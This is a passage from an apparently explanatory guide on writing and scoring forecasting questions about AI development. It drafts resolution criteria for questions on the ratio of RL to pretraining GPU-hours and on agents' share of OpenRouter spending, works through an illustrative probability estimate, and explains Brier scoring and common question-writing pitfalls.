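Whether the draft question resolved Yes or No would have depended on rules it doesn't contain. Three changes fix it. Specifying GPU-hours avoids mixing units. Pooling two years gives a larger sample. Asking whether most ratios are above 1, which is nearly the same as asking about the median, allows a developer to be counted even if it publishes only enough to show whether its model's ratio is above or below 1.

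> Will more than half of qualifying developers have an RL ratio above 1 for open-weight language models released from January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2028? The ratio is GPU-hours of RL, including rollouts and graders, divided by GPU-hours of all pretraining behind the model, including any borrowed base model. A developer qualifies if official publications available on December 31, 2028 give both figures, the chip counts and running times needed to calculate them, or bounds that show whether the ratio is above 1. Models with less than 10,000 GPU-hours of pretraining don't count, and each developer is judged on its most heavily pretrained qualifying model. If the stages used different chips, the hours are weighted by each chip's peak speed. A tie resolves No. The question is annulled if fewer than four developers qualify.

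With this wording, the question would resolve No for 2025 and 2026 combined, because Beam is above 1 but DeepSeek-R1, Olmo 3 and the Indic-first model are below it. Inkling 2 Small doesn't qualify because Thinking Machines didn't publish the number of pretraining chips. If it were included, the answer would still be No, since only two of the five models would be above 1.

There is a real risk that too few developers will publish and the question will be annulled. Resolving it will also take longer than resolving most questions, because someone would have to read many technical reports. Metaculus normally rejects questions that need more than about 15 minutes of its staff's time, so the writer should keep a public table of qualifying models from the start.

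### Agents' share of spending

Learning from live rewards is a better measure of deployment than agents' share of spending, but it is harder to resolve. OpenRouter at least publishes a number for agents' spending, while resolving a question about live rewards as "no" requires someone to establish that developers are not using them. Bosse and colleagues found that their AI resolvers struggled with obscure events of this kind, since an empty web search doesn't show that nothing happened.

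Suppose the draft question is "Will AI agents account for most use of OpenRouter in 2028?" In November 2026 the answer was Yes by tokens and spending but No by requests. The question could not have been answered in 2025, because OpenRouter's report for that year had no agent score. Specifying spending settles the unit, but agents already account for 54% of it. With a threshold of 70%, agents' spending would have to be more than twice everyone else's, up from about 1.2 times.

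> Will API keys that OpenRouter classes as agentic account for at least 70% of all spending on OpenRouter in November 2028? The question resolves on the share OpenRouter publishes by December 31, 2028, or on the latest available month of 2028 if it publishes no November figure. Total spending includes spending through keys that OpenRouter classes as neither agentic nor human. A key is agentic if it scores at least 0.5 on the seven signals OpenRouter used in 2026. If OpenRouter has changed the score, the question resolves on a figure calculated the old way, or is annulled if there is none.

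This question resolves No on the 2026 data and would have been annulled in 2025. With only one year of history, a forecaster has little basis for estimating a growth rate.

### A worked probability

The ratio question has enough history for a rough calculation. All the weights below are invented to illustrate the method.

The **starting value** is about 0.1, the median of the four qualifying ratios from 2025 and 2026. The question covers the next two-year period, so the typical ratio has two years to grow.

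**Growth.** The lines from DeepSeek-R1 to MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Beam gave growth of about 2 and 7.5 times a year, and the table below also allows for no growth. At fourfold growth, the typical ratio becomes

0.1 × 4² = 1.6

A typical ratio of 1.6 doesn't guarantee a Yes, because only a few developers will publish and the median of their ratios could fall below 1 by chance. If the logarithm of that median is normally distributed around ln(1.6) with a standard deviation of ln(4), the median has a 63% chance of being above 1. This is the share of a standard normal distribution below ln(1.6) / ln(4) = 0.34.

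| Growth in the ratio per year | Weight | Typical ratio, 2027–28 | Chance of Yes | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 times | 30% | 0.4 | 25% | 8% |
| 4 times | 30% | 1.6 | 63% | 19% |
| 7.5 times | 15% | 5.6 | 89% | 13% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **41%** |

**Disclosure.** Suppose six developers might publish the necessary figures, and each does so with probability 70%, independently of the others. The chance that at least four do is

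15 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3² + 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.74

so the chance of annulment is 26%. It would be higher if competition made them all more secretive at once.

An annulled question isn't scored, so the forecast to enter is 41%. Changing one line of the resolution criteria, so that missing data counts as No, would lower the forecast by 10 percentage points, to about 31% (0.74 × 0.41).

The starting value matters even more. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the same steps give 55%. Anyone improving the forecast should therefore look for more disclosed ratios before adjusting the growth weights.

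### Scoring the answer

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Some sites add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles every score, so scores are comparable only if they use the same version.

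The 41% forecast would score 0.35 after a Yes and 0.17 after a No. If 41% is the true chance, its expected score is

0.41 × 0.59² + 0.59 × 0.41² ≈ 0.242

A forecaster who misread the rule for missing data and entered 31% would have an expected score of 0.252, slightly worse than answering 50% without any research. Under this scoring rule, forecasters always get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

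Scores mean little without a comparison. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who gave 29% every time would have scored 0.206. The best AI model they tested on the full set, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134. They split that score into parts:

0.013 − 0.085 + 0.206 = 0.134

The 0.013 is a penalty for stated probabilities that didn't match how often events happened. The 0.085 is a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and the 0.206 measures how hard the set of questions was. Measuring the first two takes many questions, because three questions about RL can show that a forecaster was badly wrong, but not whether events they call 40% likely happen 40% of the time.

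### Common failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Upper bound set too low | Much of the forecast piles up at the top of the scale |
| Threshold already passed | The latest figure gives a Yes on at least one reading |
| Changed definition | The source renames, merges or splits a category |
| Source that only some developers feed | Different companies appear in the data each year |
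| Resolver with a stake | Whoever supplies or judges the number gains from one answer |
| Trivial pathway | Forecasters mostly discuss whether anyone will run a test or publish a figure |
| Spurious resolution | An odd case satisfies the wording but not the purpose |

The upper bound on Metaculus's question about RL papers up to 2031 is too low, with more than half of the forecast above it. Metaculus recommends an open bound if there is even a small chance that the value will fall outside the range.

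NeurIPS recently changed how it defines its RL category. *InnoEval* reports that the 2025 category gave robotics and planning as examples. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* has a heading for "Decision-making, reinforcement learning, and control" and a separate one for robotics. A rise or fall in RL papers between those years could come entirely from the new headings.

Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* illustrates a trivial pathway with a question about how efficiently the best RL agent would learn Dota 2 by 2020. The answer depended mainly on whether OpenAI would bother to build another agent. The ratio question has a mild form of this problem, since its answer depends partly on who publishes. Parallel Forecast's example of spurious resolution is a question about deaths in the South China Sea, intended to measure conflict, that would resolve if a battleship accidentally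 hit a fishing boat. The ratio question's minimum of 10,000 GPU-hours is meant to prevent a student's tiny model from resolving it spuriously.

Conflicts of interest are harder to remove. Metaculus lets only its administrators resolve questions, never the author. But OpenRouter, which sells model access to people running agents, both designs the agent score and publishes the result. A developer can also influence the ratio question by withholding an unflattering figure. Fixing the formula in advance helps, as does having two people without a financial interest work out the answer separately. In a similar check, Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve each question and a fourth step in when they disagreed, which happened on 131 of the 1,499 questions.

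Metaculus also advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words. An example is "Will a leading developer call RL its central training paradigm?" Xiaomi has already used nearly those words in its report on MiMo-V2.6, despite the model's low RL ratio.
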